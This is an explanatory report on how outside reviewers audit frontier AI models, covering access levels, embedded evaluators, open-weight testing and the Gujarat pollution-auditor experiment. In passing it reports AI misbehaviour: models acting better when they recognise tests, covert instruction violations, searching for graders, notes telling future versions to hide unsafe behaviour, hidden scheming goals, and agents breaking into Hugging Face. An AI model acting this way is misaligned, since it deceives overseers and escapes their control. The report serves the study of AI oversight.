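Suppose a company claims that its coding model doesn't try to get round the company's controls. A reviewer finds nothing wrong. What the reviewer can report depends on the access:

| What the reviewer can use | What a clean result supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The model made no visible attempt in these tests | Rare or well-hidden attempts, and good behaviour put on for a test |
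| The model's written reasoning | It also wrote down no plan to make one | Reasoning that the model didn't write down |
| Weights and activations | It behaved the same when the reviewer suppressed internal signs that it recognised a test | Whether the tools worked, and inputs nobody tried |
| Training data and earlier versions | The training that the reviewer examined did not reward such attempts | What the model does in use |
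| Records of internal use | The reviewer found no attempts in the company's real work | Attempts that the records don't reveal |
| Documents and staff | The company followed up warning signs, and employees' accounts agree with its own | Anything that employees don't know or won't discuss |

If the reviewer tries 300 tasks and sees no attempts, the true rate is probably below about 1% (with 95% confidence), provided the tasks resemble real ones. If the company's agents do 100,000 tasks a day, a 1% rate would still mean 1,000 attempts a day. Records of internal use can cover far more tasks than a test can, and those tasks are real.

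It is often doubtful that tests resemble real tasks. Alex Mallen, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure that test results reveal much about other settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford added that evaluating whole systems, or several agents working together, introduces many more sources of variation than evaluating a model alone.

A reviewer doesn't have to work through the rows of the table in order. To find out whether a company paused its training after an accident, for example, a reviewer needs records and interviews, and the weights wouldn't help.

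Even with deep access, a reviewer may have to rely heavily on the developer's word. A company could give the reviewer all the weights of a model that differs from the one it uses, by mistake or on purpose. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much the auditors must take on trust, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

AAL-1 is the best current practice, but it relies fairly heavily on what the company provides and mostly supports conclusions about a particular system. An AAL-2 audit uses more private information and examines risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

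For the coding model, auditors at AAL-1 might conclude that the version the company supplied did not try to get round its controls. At AAL-2, they could also check how the company uses and monitors the model. At AAL-4, they would presumably have to establish that the company wasn't hiding another version that behaved differently, which they could not do with access to the supplied version alone.

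### When a model recognises a test

Behavioural tests are useful only if the model behaves in much the same way when nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is being tested, can change its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, distinguishes awareness that appears in the model's written reasoning from awareness that does not.

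An outside reviewer with ordinary black-box access can't edit a model's reasoning before the model continues, which rules out experiments like the one Apollo and OpenAI ran on OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which the model considered whether it was being tested, the rate of covert actions (secret violations of its instructions) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The edits may have affected more than the model's recognition of a test, but both results suggest that o3 takes fewer covert actions when it considers whether it is being tested.

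A reviewer who can read only a model's reasoning can miss signs of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations, it found signs of unexpressed evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model expressed. In another analysis, natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions of activations can be false, showed signs of unexpressed awareness 16% of the time, although the model had never mentioned a test.

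When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of bad behaviour increased. Apollo and AVERI argue that when a developer uses such a tool in its own tests, outside reviewers should get an equivalent. Otherwise only the developer will know how the model behaves when it is less aware of being tested.

In the earlier example, 300 clean tests put the rate of attempts below about 1%. Suppose the model recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well whenever it did. Only the other 30 tests would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on the rate of attempts would rise to about 10%. The reviewer wouldn't know which 30 they were, or even that some tests should be discounted.

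In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo (2025) described a rapid rise in evaluation awareness, citing rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for some experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Some models searched their files for the program that would grade them. The models compared are too different to measure the trend reliably, but the findings make a clean black-box result hard to take at face value.

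Apollo and AVERI go further and say evaluators should assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. The measurements don't establish that, though it is a cautious working assumption for a reviewer looking for deception. Apollo runs tests of this kind, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

### What the final version can hide

Most outside tests before release examine a final or nearly final model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that this may be too late to catch a scheming model, one that pursues its own aims while hiding them from its developer.

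According to Apollo, a scheming model can escape detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too hard to interpret. Both traits may develop gradually. Partway through training, the model might openly write that it should please the grader now so that it can pursue a different goal later. By the end of training, it might no longer write this but still have that goal.

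The developer can cause this without meaning to. If it sees the alarming reasoning and trains the model on examples of better reasoning, the model's written reasoning will improve, but perhaps nothing else will. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the developer has in effect trained the model to write reasoning that doesn't worry anyone. A reviewer who sees only the final model won't know this happened.

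Models can develop unwanted habits during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Apollo proposes that outsiders examine three kinds of material:

- **Earlier versions of the model.** Testing them could reveal a habit before the model stops showing it. A developer could start by running the outsiders' tests itself, but reviewers who can question the earlier versions directly can follow up on surprising answers.
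- **Training data and rewards.** A test of an earlier version can't show whether training rewarded the habit. The data can, and it may also show whether one faulty set of examples taught the habit or hundreds of training tasks encouraged it. One faulty set would be much easier to fix.
- **The developer's decisions.** A record of what the developer noticed and how it responded would show how often it had trained away a warning sign.

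Much of this is untested. Apollo thinks scheming is likely easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model outside experiments, so nobody knows how well any method would find one. Apollo also intends to carry out these assessments itself. But the argument about corrections doesn't depend on scheming, since a developer can train away the visible signs of any fault. Reviews can also take place alongside training, so they needn't delay a release.

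Testing only before release also misses risks from internal use. A company may give a model access to its code and research for weeks before outsiders see it, and some models are never released. AISI suggests testing throughout a model's life, including when it outperforms the previous best model during training, when the company gives it new tools such as web search, and when outside research makes new abilities easier to draw out.

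### Six days with the Hugging Face records

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two worked for METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, for another AI safety nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

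METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 580 hours to read them all. Three reviewers working eight hours a day for six days would have 144 hours between them.

The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand." He also said researchers lack good ways to understand what a group of AI agents is doing and why.

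This would weaken some findings more than others. An ordinary program can count messages accurately, and a person can read and check any striking message that an AI agent finds. A conclusion that no agent had done a certain thing would have the weakest support, because the AI agents doing the search could have missed it and nobody could read everything to make sure. Investigators can estimate how many important details the AI overlooked by reading a random sample themselves. At the same speed, three people could read 600 messages in less than two hours.

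The investigation still gave the public an account of the incident that didn't come only from OpenAI, and the investigators were open about how they worked. With more time, they could have read more of the records themselves, so time limited the investigation at least as much as model access and information, which the other parts of Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy cover.

### What Altman and Amodei promised

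On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access" for the evaluators.

Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described embedded evaluators in general as having access "comparable to an employee's", which would let them observe models during training and speak directly to staff.

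By mid-October, only METR had access of roughly that kind, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

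Reuters says that METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, says Anthropic may remove the same material from METR's reports. The difference matters because a reviewer who has seen confidential material can take it into account even if the public never reads it.

Anthropic's other arrangements are narrower. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also reports early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR's investigation of how fast Anthropic was developing AI was a separate project that began before the embedded programme.

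OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the announcement, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its own terms in detail. The four have different jobs:

| Reviewer at OpenAI | Question or task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Do models secretly work against their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected models, earlier versions, relevant code, training data and results |
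| METR | What bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run might its own tests have missed? | Earlier versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests after training? | A handful of models, including at least one that is internal only, with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests and safety documents |
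| Goodfire | Can interpretability tools help to monitor and debug training? | Internal models and systems, for work aimed mainly at OpenAI's researchers |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the scope of that work was still under discussion.

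Apollo's task shows how deep access can support a narrow claim. OpenAI wants it to assess whether training encouraged models to subvert controls, whether strong tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. These questions correspond closely to different rows of the table above, and an outsider with black-box access could begin to answer only the second. But Apollo can examine only the models and periods OpenAI has agreed to, and OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

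### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint about the whole programme. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo can speak substantively only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

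Von Arx's point about employees is important because employees can tell reviewers about things the reviewers didn't know to look for. Suppose a Transluce researcher notices that OpenAI stopped using a certain test in October. An employee could search old messages for the reason and ask the person responsible, but the researcher may have to request more access and wait for OpenAI's decision. Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, so readers will at least learn about some of the gaps.

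OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said the reviewers can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

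The lack of standards is a good reason to start with pilots, but it is a weaker answer to people who compare the pilots with Altman's promise, because OpenAI already knows what its employees can see. Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. He also concludes that the programme doesn't meet the September commitment, and he is right on the terms announced so far.

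"Employee-like access" is a vague standard, since a company may keep its most sensitive research from most of its staff. Anthropic's standard, which compares a reviewer's access with that of its own risk assessment teams, is more definite. For a specific question about training, Apollo's access to OpenAI's code, data and rewards could be more useful than access to its offices and Slack. Anthropic's broader arrangement has more of an advantage in finding problems that neither side thought to include in the agreement.

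### Leaks, theft and other costs

Every extra person with access to a model or its secrets is another person who could leak them or have their account stolen. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence institute RUSI, list seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities elsewhere
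- tampering with the model
- ways round its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The report rates the severity of the risks for six types of access to a model, from ordinary queries to training data and computing infrastructure. Any of these risks could lead to somebody using the model as a weapon. The report draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and Google supported the project. The ratings are expert judgements that can help a company decide which safeguards to put first, but they don't show how often reviewers leak anything.

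Charnock and colleagues give examples of how a reviewer's access could cause harm. A reviewer who can retrain a model and study its safety filters will learn how to get round them, and a criminal could use the reviewer's notes. The probabilities that make grey-box tests more precise can also reveal facts about a model's size and design. Someone who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry one company's ideas to another. Supervising reviewers also takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and safeguards can probably keep these problems manageable.

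Hurel and colleagues base their safeguards on ordinary security principles. Each reviewer should get only the access the job requires, and only until the job is done. Companies should also plan for an eventual break-in. A company might give reviewers accounts that expire automatically, record every file they open, and have them read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. It can also let them run certain white-box tests through a programming interface without giving them the weights.

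The right protection depends on the size of the secret. Apollo points out in its July proposal that some information is valuable only in bulk. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. If a company allows only one gigabyte a day to leave its systems, copying the weights would take nearly three years. But a training method may fit in a few sentences, which a reviewer can remember without downloading anything. For secrets like that, companies rely mainly on confidentiality agreements, as they already do with financial auditors.

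A company that wants to keep the training data entirely private could run the reviewer's tests itself and return only the scores. This protects its secrets, but the reviewer has to trust the company to run the tests properly and can't look at the raw data when a score seems odd. Apollo suggests returning a few selected examples as well, or practising on an old training run whose secrets are worth less.

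*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators may also need to keep their test questions from the developer. A developer that sees the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, and a good score would then mean very little. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer, could in principle let a private test run on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues say such tools still need to become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

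## Do models with public weights get more outside scrutiny?

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the need to negotiate access. Anthropic could decide not to let British government testers test Mythos 5.1 before its release, but a developer that has published its weights can't choose who tests the model. Reviewers can run any test they like, use white-box methods, keep a copy for as long as the work takes, and publish what they find without the developer's approval.

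But permission doesn't pay anyone to do the work. Everyone had permission to read OpenSSL's code during the two years when it contained Heartbleed.

### Tests that the developers didn't request

Some of the best examples of uninvited review are government tests of Chinese open-weight models. In September 2025, CAISI, the American body that found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of openly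 malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on part of the Chrome browser. Z.ai may have known this already, but it had published no scores of its own for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so its customers had no company figures to go by.

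In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Each model had five attempts at each short task and ten at the network attack. The testers matched each open model with a closed one that did about as well, then counted the months between their releases. CAISI (2026) made a similar comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

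| Open-weight model | Tester | Subject | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
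| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two bodies used different hacking tests and both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, which is better evidence than either result alone. UK AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to have shrunk. It may be slightly smaller than measured, because the testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. Network defenders have roughly this long before attackers can get similar abilities without the safeguards.

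Testers have less freedom before a model's weights are public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to publish K3's weights. Because of how K3 was hosted, the testers could run only a selection of hacking tests, and they based its overall hacking score on one benchmark of 41 tasks. In a test involving a 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the attack in one of its ten runs.

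### An American agency judging Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said of its 2025 DeepSeek results that "American AI dominates", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency has a conflict of interest when its political superiors want a particular answer, much as a developer does when it tests its own product.

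Outside scrutiny could matter for the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three sets of mathematics problems. But it scored 44% against Opus's 60% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, and 46% against 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. DeepSeek's report includes neither of those two tests.

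To combine the scores, CAISI estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. If a model's ability is a and a task's difficulty is d, the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(d − a)). On the scale CAISI published, a lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subjects. In mathematics alone, V4 Pro did not lag behind Opus 4.6.

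CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. But it could still have chosen tests that suit American models. A model is unlikely to have seen the answers to private tests in training, but outsiders have to trust the agency that runs those tests.

To compare safeguards for its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the American models with their companies' extra filters switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 as bare weights. That comparison is sensible for a business deciding whether to download GLM-5.2, but less fair to Z.ai's own service, which CAISI warns might give different results.

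CAISI's findings on the Chinese models are mixed. V4 Pro cost less to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, although K2 solved 40% of one set of hacking challenges and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. K2 agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points in CAISI's test when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English.

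Open weights let people check the reviewer as well as the developer. Anyone, including DeepSeek, who suspects CAISI of bias can run the public tests on the same weights.

### Running the same test again

A company can change a closed model without telling the people studying it. Suppose one team gets a jailbreak to work in 20 of 200 attempts in March, and another team gets it to work in 4 of 200 in June. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, but either team may have made a mistake, or the company may have changed the model or its filters. If both teams have the same weights, they can rule out a change and compare their methods.

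*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) says that evaluators often need continual access to an unchanging model. Open weights provide this, because the developer can't alter or withdraw a copy that someone else holds.

Two testers can get different scores from the same weights. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies. CAISI also had to choose between two versions of the weights, and picked the compressed one because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. To check its set-up, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public benchmarks. But CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 on a set of browser attacks was 21.4% in that evaluation and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment later the same month, perhaps because some settings differed. To repeat a result exactly, an outsider needs the questions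 and settings as well as the weights, and CAISI keeps PortBench's questions private.

### Flaws that nobody can recall

Public weights also help people who want to remove a model's safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The best defences against such retraining last only several hundred training steps when outsiders attack them. Even if a model resists thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome its defences.

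Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can hold up better, at least for whole fields of science. But a model trained without any material on biological weapons may still be able to use a scientific paper someone gives it.

A reviewer who finds that an open model refuses dangerous requests still knows little about what people will be able to do with it, because they can retrain it. To find out, the reviewer has to retrain the model to be harmful and measure its abilities again. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only through prompts and described the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

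When outsiders find a flaw in a closed model, the developer can fix it for everyone. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI acknowledges that once it releases a model's weights, it can't add protections or revoke access.

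At that rate, there would be about 9 million downloads in the first three months, but far fewer users, since one person or automated system may download a model many times. The consequences of discovering a flaw late depend on whom it harms. A business whose AI agent is easy to hijack will probably install a corrected version, but someone using a model to design a weapon will keep the old copy. Reviews of dangerous abilities are therefore much more useful before an open release than after it, although a later review can still warn defenders and influence the next model.

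### The outside review of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI arranged a review of this kind for its attempt to make the model dangerous in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. The retrained models did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was itself below the company's "High" danger threshold in both fields.

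METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They received unpublished details of the training data and an early draft of the paper, and had an hour to question its authors. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) counts 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers considered urgent. OpenAI says it adopted 9 of the 17 that METR made, while METR (2025) counts 8, including 5 of its 6 urgent ones.

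Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to explain what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten expert scores, so it could decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version of the test, because an earlier version had overestimated their performance. It also added similar problems to the training and built a new test from 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves. gpt-oss still fell short of the expert scores on both tests.

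By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of seven suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of six for further evaluations. It also gave reasons for declining three urgent recommendations. It declined to give the model several attempts on every test and keep the best one, because it expected little improvement. A reviewer wanted to drop ProtocolQA from the danger assessment, but OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information. OpenAI also declined to compare refusals by open and closed models, because it thought it would learn little from the result.

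METR could see that its advice had improved the experiment, but it could not check the final step in OpenAI's argument, which was whether the result crossed the threshold for a High rating. METR had asked for clear criteria for that rating, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology but did not share them.

The scope was also narrow. Reviewers could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights, or whether someone with more resources than the assumed attacker could make the model dangerous. The second question matters because nobody can recall the weights once they are released, and better and cheaper retraining methods may appear later.

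Part of OpenAI's case for release was that gpt-oss did not add much to the dangers of existing open models. Two competitors, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during OpenAI's work and did about as well on the biology tests. In at least one test, OpenAI gave gpt-oss web search and trained it on dangerous tasks but did neither for the competitors. This probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which makes OpenAI's conclusion more convincing. But if five developers in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the combined increase in danger could be large even though each can truthfully say that it added little.

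The reviewers had less freedom than anyone else did once the weights were public. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

### How common is this kind of review?

gpt-oss seems to have been unusual. Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released general-purpose models in 2025, and read the technical documents for each one's most popular model family. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone retrains the model to be harmful. The others may have run such tests without reporting them.

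These figures cover what developers report, not outside review. They don't show whether open models get more independent safety studies than closed ones, or what share of open releases has no published safety evaluation. The ten families are also among the most popular, so they are a poor guide to the many models that few people download.

Counting the papers that mention each model could easily mislead. Researchers used Llama 3.3 70B in *AuditBench*, in the sandbagging game and in the replica of the hidden-objective model, so a search would make it look thoroughly reviewed. But they planted faults in it to test auditing methods, and learned very little about whether Meta's own version is safe. A useful count should cover only studies of a model as its developer released it, or as a realistic attacker might alter it. Modified copies should be counted separately, because a reviewer's findings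 about the original may not hold after retraining.

A lack of expertise, rather than the cost of running a model, can limit outside review. UK AISI estimates that one long run at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But experts had to build the simulated network, and publishing a model's weights doesn't provide that expertise.

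### What discourages people from testing closed models

Outsiders can test a closed model through its public service, but the company can close their accounts for doing so. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A researcher checking whether a model will help to make a weapon may send similar messages to a criminal's. Losing an account can end a researcher's other work on the same model.

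Some researchers may respond to the risk of a ban by avoiding the most dangerous subjects. Suppose 20 people could look for a serious flaw, each with an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one would find it is 88%. If the risk of a ban discourages 15 of them, that chance falls to 41%. Longpre and colleagues based their account of these effects on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how many people a ban or the fear of one has stopped.

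They proposed a safe harbour with two parts. A company would promise not to take legal action against people who research its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. It would also protect them from having their accounts suspended. To tell researchers from criminals, it could let universities or nonprofits vouch for them, or explain suspensions and allow appeals. Vouching would make it harder for a company to favour researchers who share its views, but people without an institution might struggle to find anyone to vouch for them. An appeal would help only after the suspension had interrupted the work.

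*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) says that companies often blocked safety research through restrictive terms or suspensions. This is a summary of the 2024 study of seven developers, not a new measurement. In 2025, OpenAI switched off its banning system for AISI's testers, which gave them much of the protection described in the safe-harbour proposal. But AISI was invited to test, and the proposal was mainly meant for people without an invitation from any company.

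Open weights don't always remove the legal risk either. Casper and colleagues say that many open-weight developers want to help researchers, and some take part in programmes that reward people for finding flaws. But some major developers don't consistently offer a safe harbour, and put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith tests of their safeguards.

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs to know where to report it. Longpre and colleagues describe wide differences in how companies handle reports and whether they reply. Researchers were unsure whether to warn the company before publishing, and whether to publish the prompts that exposed the flaw. Some told only a few close contacts. Clear disclosure rules would help. Reports would also be more useful if they gave the model version, the exact input, the settings and how often the flaw appeared, so that the company could reproduce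 it.

For an open model, telling the developer about a problem may not be enough, because other companies may be running copies or selling products based on modified versions, and the developer may not know who they are. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone which model another came from. But tracing every model on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, according to Casper and colleagues, and current methods can't handle models made by merging several others.

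## Does it matter who picks and pays the reviewer, and who controls publication?

A reviewer with good access, enough time and the right skills can still have a reason to write what the developer wants to read. If the developer picks the reviewer, pays for the work and approves the report, a reviewer that reports an unwelcome finding may lose future work. The strongest evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

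### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting industrial plants to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reports the readings. Under the usual arrangement, the plant chose and paid the auditor. On paper, the safeguards were that auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

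In practice, a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors who were paid so little were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to follow new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the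 fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The engineers also checked some of the plants still under the old rules. At these plants, auditors had reported only 7% of airborne particle readings as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% of readings as just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

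Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that figure by 81%, to about 5%. Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit when only about 56% were, so roughly a third of the passes were false. If the same share of readings had been within the limit under the new rules, about one pass in eleven would have been false.

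The improvement can't have come from better firms taking the work. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and those 15 reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them than at the plants that had.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The size of the estimate depends partly on a few extremely high readings under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

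Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, perhaps because the regulator seldom took severe action over small violations. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or disconnected its utilities over 70% of the time.

The experiment can't show which of the new rules had the largest effect, because all of them applied to every plant in the new scheme. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules depended on one another. A plant could easily bribe a well-paid auditor whose work nobody checks, and an auditor who needs plants to hire it again has a reason to be lenient even if someone checks some of its work.

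Gujarat made random assignment compulsory across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her colleagues belong. J-PAL says the experiment cut air and water pollution by 28%, but the effect on air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What carries over to AI

The finding about firms that worked under both sets of rules is the most relevant to AI. It suggests that choosing reputable reviewers isn't enough, because the same people may report differently when their income depends on the company they review.

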